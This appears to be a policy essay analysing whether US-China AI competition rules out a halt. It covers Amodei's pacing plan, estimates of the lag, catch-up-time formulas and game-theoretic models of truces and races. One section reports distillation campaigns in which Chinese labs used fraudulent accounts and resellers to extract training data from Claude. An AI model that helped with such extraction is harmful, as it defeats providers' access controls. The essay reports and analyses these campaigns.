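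Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, took a softer line, accepting the need for "some guardrails" but not wanting the United States to lose its edge over China, which he called a national security threat. Leavy (2026) argued in the UnHerd article *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that Trump was only half right about who was winning. He thinks a country can win either by owning the open-weight models that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first, and that Amodei's plan would harm America's chances at both. He says China already leads in open-weight models, and his evidence is the number of Qwen downloads.

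Senator Bernie Sanders thought Amodei had asked for too little. He wanted Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, to negotiate a treaty under which both countries would pause AI and ban superintelligence. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that by early October Trump had also rejected such cooperation.

The administration did accept some safeguards. On 29 September the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Amodei later noted that the accord also favoured steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

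### The November plan and Sacks's reply

At the end of November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing in general. He also called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has benefits, and that companies can build it safely. This position is hard to reconcile with his support, reported by Betz, for a verifiable freeze that includes China, unless he thinks that China would never accept one or that nobody could verify it.

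The speed limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day version. Amodei's preferred approach to pacing in general is to block models that reach dangerous capabilities without matching safeguards, rather than to cap the compute companies use for research. Under that approach, a government agency could stop a training run inside a company. Parekh compares this to a licence to train in *AI: Pacing 2.0* (2026).

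One such wait would fit inside a lead of four to eight months. Two or three in a row could use up the lead if all other work stopped and China did not slow down at all. In practice, they should use up less of it, because researchers could keep working during each wait without the newest model's help.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Amodei responds to the worry about China by arguing that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and has other ways to hold China back. Mowshowitz agrees. Amodei backs three bills on export controls to help hold China back.

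Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading companies were trying to shape the rules in their own favour. Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that in September Sacks had already described the alarm about AI as a political ploy and suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation. These charges are about the companies' motives and would be just as strong if China had no AI industry.

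On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training its most capable models in September, without waiting for China or its American rivals to do the same. The pause was temporary and covered one company, so it is weak evidence of what a government could do, but competition with China did not prevent OpenAI from pausing.

### What a lead is worth

Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he objects that Amodei never explains what "leading" means. Different countries can lead in benchmark scores, hacking, robotics, manufacturing or getting AI into factories and hospitals, and a lead on a leaderboard may vanish with the next release. Bauschard thinks a lead matters when it changes what one side can do to the other, for example if China had AI that could attack American weapons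 systems in ways that American defences could neither detect nor repair.

He also asks how a better model becomes power. Drones need minerals, factories, energy, engineers and trained military units, and a higher benchmark score supplies none of them. This weakens the claim that a small lead in models is decisive, but it does not clearly favour slowing down. If factories matter as much as models, a country with more factories, which might well be China, could turn a small lead in AI into military strength sooner.

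He also objects that Amodei warns AI could escape human control but assumes, in the passage on China, that it will obey the state that owns it. Amodei can reply that he fears both outcomes, and he does say that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent. The objection still has some force, since a country gains little by being first to build AI it cannot control.

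A large American lead could also be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that China might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI companies if it believed they were close to AI with general human-level ability. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that Washington's winner-takes-all view of AI raises the risk of conflict over Taiwan. If these warnings are right, the race argument leaves out a risk of trying to keep a long lead.

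Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, disputes the premise that the US would lose too much by slowing down. He estimates that the US leads China by only a few months in research but has about nine times as much compute, and he thinks the compute matters more.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Americans seem more willing to slow down than their president. In spring 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Schmidt founded, asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development. Eighty per cent said yes, and 9 per cent preferred to develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules.

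An earlier poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, dealt more directly with a race. Time magazine reported in July 2024 that three quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The wording probably raised that share, since few people are against being careful.

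Neither question described the hard case, in which the United States slows down and China does not. Support might be much lower if one did. The midterm elections of November 2026 are even harder to interpret. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and candidates for governor who promised tougher rules on data centres won in several states, but voters' objections to data centres often concerned farmland, water and electricity bills.

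### Did parity trigger the argument?

If parity were the reason a halt is ruled out, we would expect people to have started saying so when the gap closed, and to have said it less whenever they thought the gap was wide. The table compares the gap each speaker assumed with the measured gap.

| Date | Speaker | Gap assumed | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Schmidt | two to three years (his figure from 2024) | China took 14 months to pass GPT-4 |
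| May 2025 | Vance | none given | at least 4 months |
| June 2025 | Sacks | three to six months | at least 4 months |
| September 2026 | Trump | about a year | 4 to 8 months |

The assumed gap shrank and then grew again, while the conclusion stayed much the same. Trump's figure was two to four times the one Sacks had given fifteen months earlier, although the measurements do not show the gap widening by nearly that much. Trump may not have believed his figure, since presidents like to say that their country is winning, but even then he was arguing that America should protect a lead, not that it had lost one. A few prominent statements can't show how common the argument was at each date, but one clear case from 2023 is enough to show that people did not need parity to make it.

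A defender of the parity view could reply that a smaller gap made an old argument more convincing. This is right as arithmetic. Schmidt's objection to a six-month halt was weak in 2023 by his own figures, but it would have been much stronger in 2026. Amodei's proposal depends on this reasoning, since he would allow less slowing as the lead shrank.

It is less clear that the smaller gap persuaded more people. R1 gave the argument a large audience, and Sacks was using it within a week. But the heads of the leading American companies moved toward favoring a slowdown. Amodei saw little sense in a pause in 2023, when the gap was wider, but wanted to slow down in 2026. Altman and Hassabis, who had not signed the 2023 letter, backed him. Their change of mind does not prove that the smaller gap had no influence, because AI had also become much more capable and alarming, which could have outweighed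 it.

The assumption that China would keep going if America stopped was the one that hardly changed. Vance raised it as a question and Sacks treated the answer as obvious, and neither needed to know the size of the gap.

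## How long could the United States stop before China caught up?

If China kept going after the United States stopped, the United States could still halt for some months before it fell behind, and probably for longer than China's lag suggests. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the American lead at four to eight months in its August 2026 set of proposals, *How to pace the US frontier*. It also estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The second figure is larger because China makes some of its progress by learning from American work, and a halt would cut off the supply of new work.

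### Why catching up can take longer than the lag

The catch-up time, the number of months a follower needs to reach a leader that has stopped, can be longer than the lag. A follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, which means learning from the leader's published research, models and outputs. After a halt, the leader's existing models stay in use, so the follower can still learn from them, but the leader adds nothing new. The closer the follower gets, the less it has left to copy, so it must make the final advances through its own research.

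scaling01 makes a similar distinction between a backward-looking gap and a forward-looking one. Looking backward, Kimi K3 was four to five months behind in July 2026. Looking forward, the Chinese trend line reaches the estimated score of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, eleven months after Anthropic announced that model, with a range of roughly nine to fourteen months. Part of the difference probably arises because Mythos Preview was well above the earlier American trend. The projection also assumes that Chinese companies keep improving at the rate they managed while American companies kept releasing new models. If they learn a lot from those releases, they would take longer to reach a leader that had halted.

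### How much Chinese companies take from American models

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the most detailed public figures on distillation. In February 2026 the company accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers, one of which, the company said, ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

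Some of the prompts would have produced training data directly. DeepSeek had Claude write out the step-by-step reasoning behind finished answers and grade answers against criteria. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. After a halt, MiniMax would have had no newer model to move to.

Anthropic concludes that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on American models, but the number of exchanges doesn't establish how large that part is. MiniMax accounted for about four fifths of them and DeepSeek for less than 1 per cent, although DeepSeek's models were among the best in China. A small number of exchanges can still matter a great deal, since DeepSeek used only about 800,000 examples to pass R1's reasoning skills on to smaller models. Anthropic also competes with these companies, and in the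 same announcement it used its findings to argue for export controls.

American officials and other companies have made similar accusations. In February, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American capabilities (Taipei Times, 2026). In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused mostly Chinese groups of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). He also conceded that the copies lack the originals' full capabilities (Washington Examiner, *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, 2026).

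By September, US agencies had accused six Chinese companies of distillation, and Anthropic had accused seven. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither set of disclosures measures how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, job advertisements and other records, and found Chinese organisations using the outputs of American models in increasingly sophisticated ways.

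Mahmood (2026), in testimony to the House committee on China, said that DeepSeek had created R1 through a distillation attack. DeepSeek had denied part of this in September 2025, when Nature published the R1 paper. It said it had not deliberately trained the underlying model on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages it had collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. If so, some diffusion can happen without fake accounts, because American models' outputs are all over the internet. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai interpret the accusations as a new round of technology controls, driven by American unease about Chinese open models. They may be right about the motive, but that doesn't settle whether the distillation happened.

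The sharpest dispute has been over Kimi K3. In July, Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop the model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026). But Fable 5 had been public for only 37 days when Moonshot announced Kimi K3, so Fable's outputs probably affected only the last stages of training.

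Kimi K3 also contains much original engineering. Diogenes's technical notes, *Kimi K3*, describe Moonshot's own methods for handling very long inputs, dividing a huge model into many specialised parts, and passing information between its layers. American developers copy Chinese methods too. In 2024 DeepSeek published GRPO, a way of training a model by comparing several of its answers to the same question, and a year later the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle was using it. The largest American companies say little about how they build their models, so outsiders can't tell how much they have borrowed.

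China's speed may have causes other than distillation. scaling01 found that since about the autumn of 2025 the leading Chinese companies had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index, despite having less compute. Distillation would explain that, but so would training for well-known tests, or scaling01's choice to look at the two fastest-improving Chinese companies. Following may also be easier than leading, because the leader has already found out which ideas work. A crackdown on fake accounts would not stop this form of diffusion.

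The closest thing to a measurement is an estimate by DeepSeek researchers that their lag of three to six months could reach nine months without distillation. That would mean distillation saves them three to six months, though the researchers have a stake in the answer.

### Would an American slowdown slow everyone?

*America First*, an online essay written soon after the employees' letter of July 2026, argues that the United States might be able to slow the whole world down without a treaty if China depends heavily on American models. It points out that some people who oppose slowing down say both that China copies American models and that China would overtake America if America slowed. These claims are in tension, because a company that relies on copying can keep up with the leader but may not be able to overtake it.

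The essay also suggests that American companies could slow the release of new capabilities without slowing their internal work as much. Chinese companies would then have less to copy, and the United States would keep its lead. But this would do little to address worries about what AI does inside the companies.

The essay offers thin evidence that Chinese progress depends on American progress. It describes this evidence as mostly "a few interesting tweets" and calls the conclusion speculation. It proposes measuring what proportion of each foreign model's capability comes from public American models, which nobody seems to have done yet.

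The AI Futures Project makes a weaker version of the argument. It expects American pacing to leave Chinese companies with weaker models to distil and weaker algorithms to steal, which would slow China somewhat but not stop it. A unilateral halt would have nearly the same effect as a mutual one only if China made almost no progress through its own research. If China made slow progress, the United States could halt for only a limited time before China caught up, depending on how slow that progress was.

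### A formula for the catch-up time

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, works out mathematically how long catching up would take. In his model, each month the follower's own research adds a fixed amount of capability, *a*, and diffusion closes a fixed share, δ (delta), of the remaining gap. If the gap is *G*, the follower advances at *a* + δ*G* per month.

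When the leader halts, the gap shrinks at exactly that speed. It shrinks quickly at first and then more slowly, because δ*G* falls along with *G*. Solving for the moment when the gap reaches zero gives the catch-up time, T*:

T* = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀ / a

Here G₀ is the gap on the day of the halt, and ln is the natural logarithm. The quantity u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research on that day. If u is 4, diffusion supplies 80 per cent of the follower's progress.

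If China was six months behind the United States and keeping pace with it before the halt, with about 80 per cent of its progress coming from diffusion, then u is 3.9 and δ is 13 per cent a month. China would catch up in about twelve months (ln 4.9 ÷ 0.13), twice its original lag. The table shows the gap over that year, measured in months of American progress at the pre-halt speed.

| Months since the halt | Gap left | Follower's speed (% of its old speed) | Share of progress from diffusion (%) |
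|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 100 | 80 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 67 | 70 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 45 | 55 |
| 9 | 0.7 | 30 | 33 |
| 12 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

The follower closes more than two thirds of the gap in the first six months and takes another six to close the rest. Someone watching the scores would therefore see China gaining very fast early in the halt and might expect it to catch up several months before it did.

Gan's main results come from a fuller version in which research accelerates, because compute grows and better AI helps to build better AI. That version also gives a catch-up time of twelve months for a six-month lag, with diffusion supplying 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress and closing 10.6 per cent of the gap each month. With those two figures, the simple formula would give about sixteen months, which is too long because the formula leaves out how the follower's own research speeds up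 during the catch-up.

### What would make the time shorter

If the follower has been keeping pace, the catch-up time T* depends only on the lag and *s*, the share of progress that comes from diffusion: T* = lag × −ln(1 − s) / s. The table gives the catch-up time in months for several combinations of lag and *s*.

| Lag (months) | No diffusion | Half from diffusion | 80% from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
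| 1 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 8.0 |
| 6 | 6.0 | 8.3 | 12.1 |
| 8 | 8.0 | 11.1 | 16.1 |

Evaluators have measured lags of four to eight months, which would let the United States halt for four to sixteen months before China caught up. With a lag of one month, it could halt for two months at most. At parity, China would pull ahead as soon as the United States stopped. The race argument therefore holds for a unilateral halt at parity, but it is much weaker at the measured gap.

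Gan's fuller version gives similar results. With the lag held at six months, the catch-up time falls from 12.0 months to 9.1 if diffusion accounts for 61 per cent of the follower's progress, to 7.6 if it accounts for 41 per cent, and to 6.0 if it accounts for none. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months. It could advance faster than the leader did at the same level because both countries' compute would have grown since then.

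These figures raise a doubt about the twelve-month baseline. If diffusion supplies 81 per cent of China's progress, China's own research must run at only 13 per cent of the American speed at the same level of capability. Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so that speed implies that China has 1.7 per cent of American compute. But Parrack's estimate that the United States has nine times as much compute would give China about 11 per cent, and so a third of the American research speed. At that speed, China would catch up in about eight and a half months, judging by the neighbouring cases in Gan's results. Twelve months could still be right if export controls make Chinese chips less useful than the totals suggest, or if Chinese companies need more of their chips to serve customers.

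A follower that depends heavily on diffusion takes a long time to catch up compared with its lag. The United States still gains by cutting diffusion, because a follower that copies more slowly takes longer to close any given gap. In Gan's fuller version, halving the diffusion rate at the time of the halt lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter instead, as tighter chip controls might, lengthens it to 13.5 months.

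The United States could stop for longer if a crackdown began well before the halt, because China's lag would have time to grow. If the lag grew to nine months, as DeepSeek's researchers thought possible, the same two-to-one ratio would allow a halt of eighteen months.

Such a crackdown is under way but incomplete. In April, a House committee approved a bill that would list the organisations responsible for distillation and allow sanctions on them (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, 2026). Direct attacks may be fairly simple to block, but Chinese companies can also buy other people's conversations with American models, which is harder to prevent (Martindale, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, 2026). Beijing has threatened countermeasures if Washington tries to constrain Chinese models.

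### Slowing down instead of stopping

A leader that slows down but keeps moving may never lose its lead. In Gan's simple version, diffusion falls to zero as the follower catches up, leaving it with only its own research. The follower therefore can't overtake a leader that advances at least as fast as that research does. If the leader is slower, the follower eventually passes it, unless the leader reaches the final milestone first.

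In the example with a twelve-month catch-up time, China's own research runs at about a fifth of the United States' normal speed. The United States could therefore slow to a quarter of its normal speed and stay barely ahead indefinitely.

Slowing down first would shorten the time the United States could later stop before China caught up. If the United States moved at half speed for a long time, its lead would settle at about 2.2 months of normal progress. If it then stopped altogether, China would catch up in about seven months instead of twelve. If it had been moving at a quarter of normal speed, China would catch up in only about six weeks.

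In the fuller version, a leader that normally devotes half its compute to making models more capable could cut that share to as little as 0.86 per cent and keep its lead, because its compute keeps doubling every six months. If it cut the share to 0.5 per cent and devoted a quarter of its compute to safety research, the follower would overtake it after about twenty months. These shares depend on the same weak estimate of how fast China's own research runs. If that research ran at a third of the American speed, the leader would need a share of about 5.6 per cent, because the required share rises with the square of the follower's speed.

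### How pacing could raise the risk

Gan also asks whether pacing in one country would make the world safer if the other kept racing. The model covers the period from AI that automates the engineering work in AI research to AI that outperforms human experts in every field. At full speed, this period lasts eighteen months. If the leader has no rival, the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent, a judgement Gan takes from the AI Futures Project. If a rival is racing as well, the chance is 80 per cent. Nobody knows whether these probabilities are close to right, so the comparison between policies is more useful than the level of risk.

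| American policy while the follower races | Chance of catastrophe (%) | From the leader's AI | From the follower's AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80 | 67 | 13 |
| 12-month halt, with safety research | 29 | 19 | 10 |
| 12-month halt, all compute to customers | 71 | 53 | 18 |
| 5% of compute for capabilities, 25% for safety | 41 | 11 | 31 |
| Only older models may do AI research | 87 | 51 | 36 |
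| Monthly limit on risk | 97 | 49 | 47 |

The last two policies raise the global risk, even though without a rival they would lower the leader's risk from 75 per cent to 68 and 65 per cent. They slow the leader mainly in the late stages, when AI is most powerful. The follower, which does less safety research, then has time to reach the same dangerous level, and both countries' systems can cause a catastrophe. Limits on research compute spread the delay over the whole period and give the follower less time at that level.

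This is awkward for the AI Futures Project, which proposed versions of all three rules and prefers a limit on risk because it slows companies down late, when the project thinks extra time is most valuable. But the project acknowledges that spending more time at lower levels might be better if companies can't prevent theft and distillation. It would also relax the limit if China sped up, whereas Gan tests a fixed limit.

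The finding depends on Gan's assumption that once one country reaches the final level, the danger from both countries' AI is over, perhaps because the winner uses its AI to defend against the other's. Under this assumption, any rule that delays reaching that level prolongs the danger from the follower.

If the danger continues until the follower finishes too, the chance of catastrophe is 99 per cent both at full speed and with a monthly limit on risk, and 97 per cent with the rule about older models. The perverse effect disappears, but so does most of the benefit of a twelve-month halt, which leaves the chance at 94 per cent. A unilateral halt looks useful in this model largely because of the assumption that everyone is safe once the leader wins.

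### Spending the lead

If China needs a year to catch up, the United States could halt, use the months for safety research, and start again before China drew level. The AI Futures Project recommends keeping this option, and thinks the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. It estimates that pacing by America alone can gain "at most a year or so", compared with years or possibly decades for an international agreement.

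If Amodei measures the democracies' lead as a lag, his rule for how far they can slow down may be too cautious, since a six-month lag could allow a halt of eight to twelve months. But a government that used all of that time would restart level with China, with no margin for error. It would also have to notice how fast China was gaining and get its companies working again before China caught up, and both would take time.

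The United States could regain part of its lead after a halt. In the simple version, a six-month halt would reduce the gap from 6.0 months of normal progress to 1.9, and after a year back at full speed the gap would grow back to 5.2. A leader with better research pulls away from a follower that relies on copying, so the United States could stop for more than twelve months in total without losing its lead if it split the time into several short halts with full-speed periods between them. This works only while American research is much faster than Chinese research, which is a matter of compute and talent more than of the latest scores.

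### How reliable is the estimate of a year?

The twelve-month figure is a judgement by the AI Futures Project. Gan puts it into a model together with a six-month lag, and calculates how much of China's progress must come from diffusion for both numbers to be true. With the same twelve months and the project's range of leads, the simple version of the model gives a diffusion share of 94 per cent for a four-month lead and 58 per cent for an eight-month lead. Gan says that nobody has measured the share directly. The model therefore can't confirm that China would need a year, and anyone who thinks that China does half of its own research should expect a shorter time.

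Theft is a more serious problem. Unlike the diffusion in the formula, stealing the parameters of the best American model would let China close the gap in a day, and the AI Futures Project says American companies are far from secure against a determined government. A halt would give China more time to steal a model, but it would also give American companies time to improve their security before they built anything more powerful. For this reason, the project thinks pacing combined with a rush to improve security could leave the United States with a larger lead later.

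A leader that pauses long enough to be overtaken may still finish first. Gan models a leader that stops for 36 months while a follower continues at full speed. The follower catches up after a year and moves ahead, but the leader still finishes first, at month 39.6. American compute doubles six times during the pause, so the leader restarts with 64 times as much and needs less than four months for work that would otherwise have taken eighteen. Once the follower is ahead, it has nobody to copy. The leader doesn't copy the follower in this model either, although American companies could presumably learn from Chinese open-weight models, as they already have.

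This result also depends on China's own research being weak. If it ran at a third of the American speed, China would finish at about month 34 under Gan's equations, while the United States was still waiting. In that case, the United States could still halt for a little over two years and finish first, if its companies kept buying chips at the same rate during the halt. Investors might not fund those purchases, though customers would still be using the existing models.

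Whether finishing first is all that matters depends on what a country can do with a temporary lead. If only AI that outperforms every human expert gives a decisive advantage, the United States could tolerate being behind for a year or two. But if China could use a lead of a few months to disable American weapons or computer networks, as in Bauschard's example, the United States would have to restart before China caught up, even though it would still finish first if it restarted later.

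## Why might equal rivals find it easier to agree to stop?

If China is only slightly behind, the United States has little time to stop alone before China catches up. Either country could also lose the race if neither stops. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), published six weeks after DeepSeek released R1, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argued that the second point matters more. They doubted that China had caught up, but thought that if it had, both countries should race less.

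### The footrace

Goldstein and Salib imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets a bullet in the head. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, while the opponent starts ten miles from it, should probably run. If both start at mile zero and can agree to cancel the race, they should, even though neither gets the money.

They think AI offers a similar prize (economic and military dominance) and a similar penalty. As the rivals draw level, the leader's expected gain from racing falls and the range of likely outcomes widens, so that "both riches and ruin start to look probable". Both changes give a risk-averse government, one that would give up some expected gain to avoid a terrible result, reason to prefer a truce.

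They propose a truce in the form of a joint laboratory rather than a halt. An American and a Chinese chief executive would run it together, and the two governments would share control and tax revenue equally. The laboratory would have to stay at the frontier, so that both countries got the most powerful systems at the same time and neither was tempted to strike before the other caught up. They returned to the idea in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025).

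The argument about the fear of losing also applies to a halt, and cancelling a footrace is more like a halt than like a joint laboratory. Other parts of the case for a joint laboratory apply less well. Goldstein and Salib promise faster growth and cures for diseases, and a halt would delay any of these that need better models. A halt would also leave the existing gap between the two countries in place, while a joint laboratory would close it.

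### How close is close enough?

In the invented payoffs used earlier, winning is worth +1, losing −2 and a truce 0. If a country's chance of winning is *p*, racing is worth *p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 2. Racing is therefore better than a truce only if *p* is above two thirds.

| American chance of winning (%) | Value of racing to the US | Value of racing to China | Who prefers a truce |
|---|---|---|---|
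| 50 | −0.5 | −0.5 | both |
| 60 | −0.2 | −0.8 | both |
| 70 | 0.1 | −1.1 | China |
| 90 | 0.7 | −1.7 | China |

If losing is twice as bad as winning is good, both countries prefer a truce as long as neither has more than a two-thirds chance of winning, so the argument does not need exact parity. The cut-off depends on how bad losing is relative to how good winning is. If losing were nine times as bad, the leading country would refuse a truce only if its chance of winning was above 90 per cent. If losing were only as bad as winning is good, no odds would make both sides strictly prefer a truce.

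Compensation could also make up for unequal odds. At 90 per cent, the United States would need concessions worth at least 0.7 to give up the race, and China would gain 1.7 from ending it. If China could offer concessions worth 1, both would come out ahead. A deal is therefore possible in principle at any gap, and parity helps mainly because it removes the need for very large concessions that the leader would have to trust.

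Evaluators measure the gap in months, but each country's odds of finishing first also depend on how uncertain the timing is. Suppose the United States expects to reach decisive AI six months before China, and the true difference follows a bell curve around that estimate. If the standard deviation is 14 months, the United States has about a two-thirds chance of finishing first, which is just low enough for it to accept a truce, but if the standard deviation is six months, its chance rises to 84 per cent and it would rather race. The same six-month gap may therefore be close to parity while decisive AI is years away and its timing is uncertain, but a large lead once it is near. America's advantage in compute would improve its odds further.

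### A catastrophe that hits both

Racing might also end in a catastrophe, such as humans losing control of AI, that hurts both countries. Let *q* be the chance of this, and suppose for now that a truce avoids it. If catastrophe is as bad as losing, racing is worth (1 − *q*)(3*p* − 2) − 2*q*. The table gives the chance of winning above which a country would rather race, both for this case and for a catastrophe five times as bad as losing.

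| Chance that racing ends in catastrophe (%) | Cut-off if catastrophe is worth −2 (%) | Cut-off if catastrophe is worth −10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 | 67 |
| 5 | 70 | 84 |
| 10 | 74 | none: a truce is always better |
| 20 | 83 | none: a truce is always better |
| 30 | 95 | none: a truce is always better |

If the race carries a 20 per cent risk of the milder catastrophe, both countries prefer a truce as long as neither has more than an 83 per cent chance of winning. A 10 per cent risk of the worse catastrophe is enough to make even a country that is certain to win prefer a truce. So the more dangerous the race is, the less a deal depends on parity. This effect would be smaller if the truce left some of the danger in place.

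However, governments act on the risk they believe in. If President Trump is as unworried about extinction and as sure of America's lead as he says, his beliefs probably put him near the top row of the table with good odds of winning, so this argument gives him little reason to stop.

In Gan's model of an agreement, two equal rivals gain from mutual restraint mainly because it lowers a danger they share. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 from restraint and 1.0 from racing, with a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe under restraint and 40 per cent in a race. The lower risk accounts for 0.9 of the 1.5 gain, and savings on development account for the other 0.6. Fear of defeat adds nothing, because Gan gives each country the same share of control either way and assumes no aversion to risk. His payoffs are invented, like the ones above, but they show that equal rivals can have good reason to stop even if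 neither particularly fears coming second.

### When both expect to win

The United States and China will agree to stop only if each believes it might well lose. Suppose that, compared with stopping, winning the race is worth 1 to either country and losing is worth −2. If each thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, each expects to gain 0.1 by racing, so both race. At least one of them must be wrong, since their chances cannot add up to 140 per cent, and their combined payoff from racing is actually −1.

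Countries can easily misjudge their relative strength in AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. They worry that two countries could go to war because each expected to win. The same confidence could stop them from making a deal in peacetime. One government might look at leaderboards and the other at chips, and each could find reason to think it would win.

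The two sides may agree that America is ahead. Trump and DeepSeek's founder have both said so, though the founder does not speak for his government. But a government can accept that it is behind today and still expect to win, perhaps because it has more factories or electricity.

In the example, a small shared danger could offset slight overconfidence. A 5 per cent chance of a catastrophe as bad as losing raises the cut-off to 70.2 per cent, just enough for both overconfident rivals to accept a truce. If each thought it had an 80 per cent chance of winning, the chance of catastrophe would have to be about 17 per cent.

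### Is an extra step worth more at a tie?

Goldstein and Salib accept that a larger lead in AI could bring larger rewards, unlike in a footrace, where winning by an inch earns the same prize as winning by a mile. In their illustration, AI that is 5 per cent better than a rival's might capture an extra 5 per cent of the world's output, while AI that is 10 per cent better might capture an extra 20 per cent. The second five points of advantage would then be worth three times as much as the first five.

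If an AI race has "momentum", each step ahead is worth more than the one before. A country that is already ahead then has more reason to push harder, but two countries that are level gain the least from an extra step. If one takes that step, the other can also match it, which leaves both level again but poorer.

A government that looks ahead would value the first step for the more valuable steps that follow, so that step is worth little only if the rival can keep up. Chinese companies have often matched American models within months, which supports Goldstein and Salib's argument, but America's advantage in compute suggests that China could not match every increase in effort.

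In a race for a single prize, extra effort raises a country's chance of winning most when the rivals are tied. Researchers often model such races with a logistic curve, on which a little extra effort raises that chance in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the country's current chance of winning. This is 0.25 at even odds and 0.09 when the leader has a 90 per cent chance, so the same effort raises the chance nearly three times as much at a tie. If AI has a threshold beyond which one country can dominate the other, the AI race is probably more like this kind of race.

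Parity can therefore make both stopping and racing more attractive. Two evenly matched countries would have strong reasons to agree to a halt, but if they couldn't get one, each would develop AI as fast as possible. Whether they could trust each other to stop is a separate problem.

### What models of technology races find

The best-known formal model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), implies that a race between evenly matched teams is especially dangerous. Each team has some capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The probability that this AI succeeds equals the winner's safety level. If it fails, it causes a disaster for everyone.

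When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. Enmity ranges from 0, if a team doesn't care which team succeeds, to 1, if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If enmity is 0.5, a lead of 0.5 lets the leader take every precaution. A lead of 0.1 gives a safety level of 0.2 and an 80 per cent chance of disaster, and a tie gives a safety level of zero and makes disaster certain.

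Knowledge can make things worse. For two teams with maximum enmity and capabilities drawn from between 0 and 2, the formulas give these risks:

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster (%) |
|---|---|
| nobody's capability, including their own | 0 |
| only their own capability | 33 |
| everyone's capability | 42 |

Teams that know each other's capabilities as well as their own cut corners when those capabilities are close. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners when it is weak, and two rivals are less often both weak than similar in capability.

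Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, show that this result depends on the best performer always winning. They add luck to the model and vary the race's "decisiveness", or how reliably a small performance advantage brings victory. Revealing capabilities still makes a very decisive race more dangerous, but it makes a less decisive one safer, because countries that learn they are far apart compete less and countries that learn they are close have less to gain by cutting corners. In their main example, the effect reverses at a decisiveness of 6, where an advantage of 0.1 gives about a 65 per cent chance of winning.

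In their simulations, the race is still most dangerous when the rivals know they are tied, though the danger shrinks as luck matters more. Their example is the space race. Before Sputnik, President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority for the American satellite programme. After the Soviet launch revealed a close rival, the United States sped up and launched its own satellite four months later.

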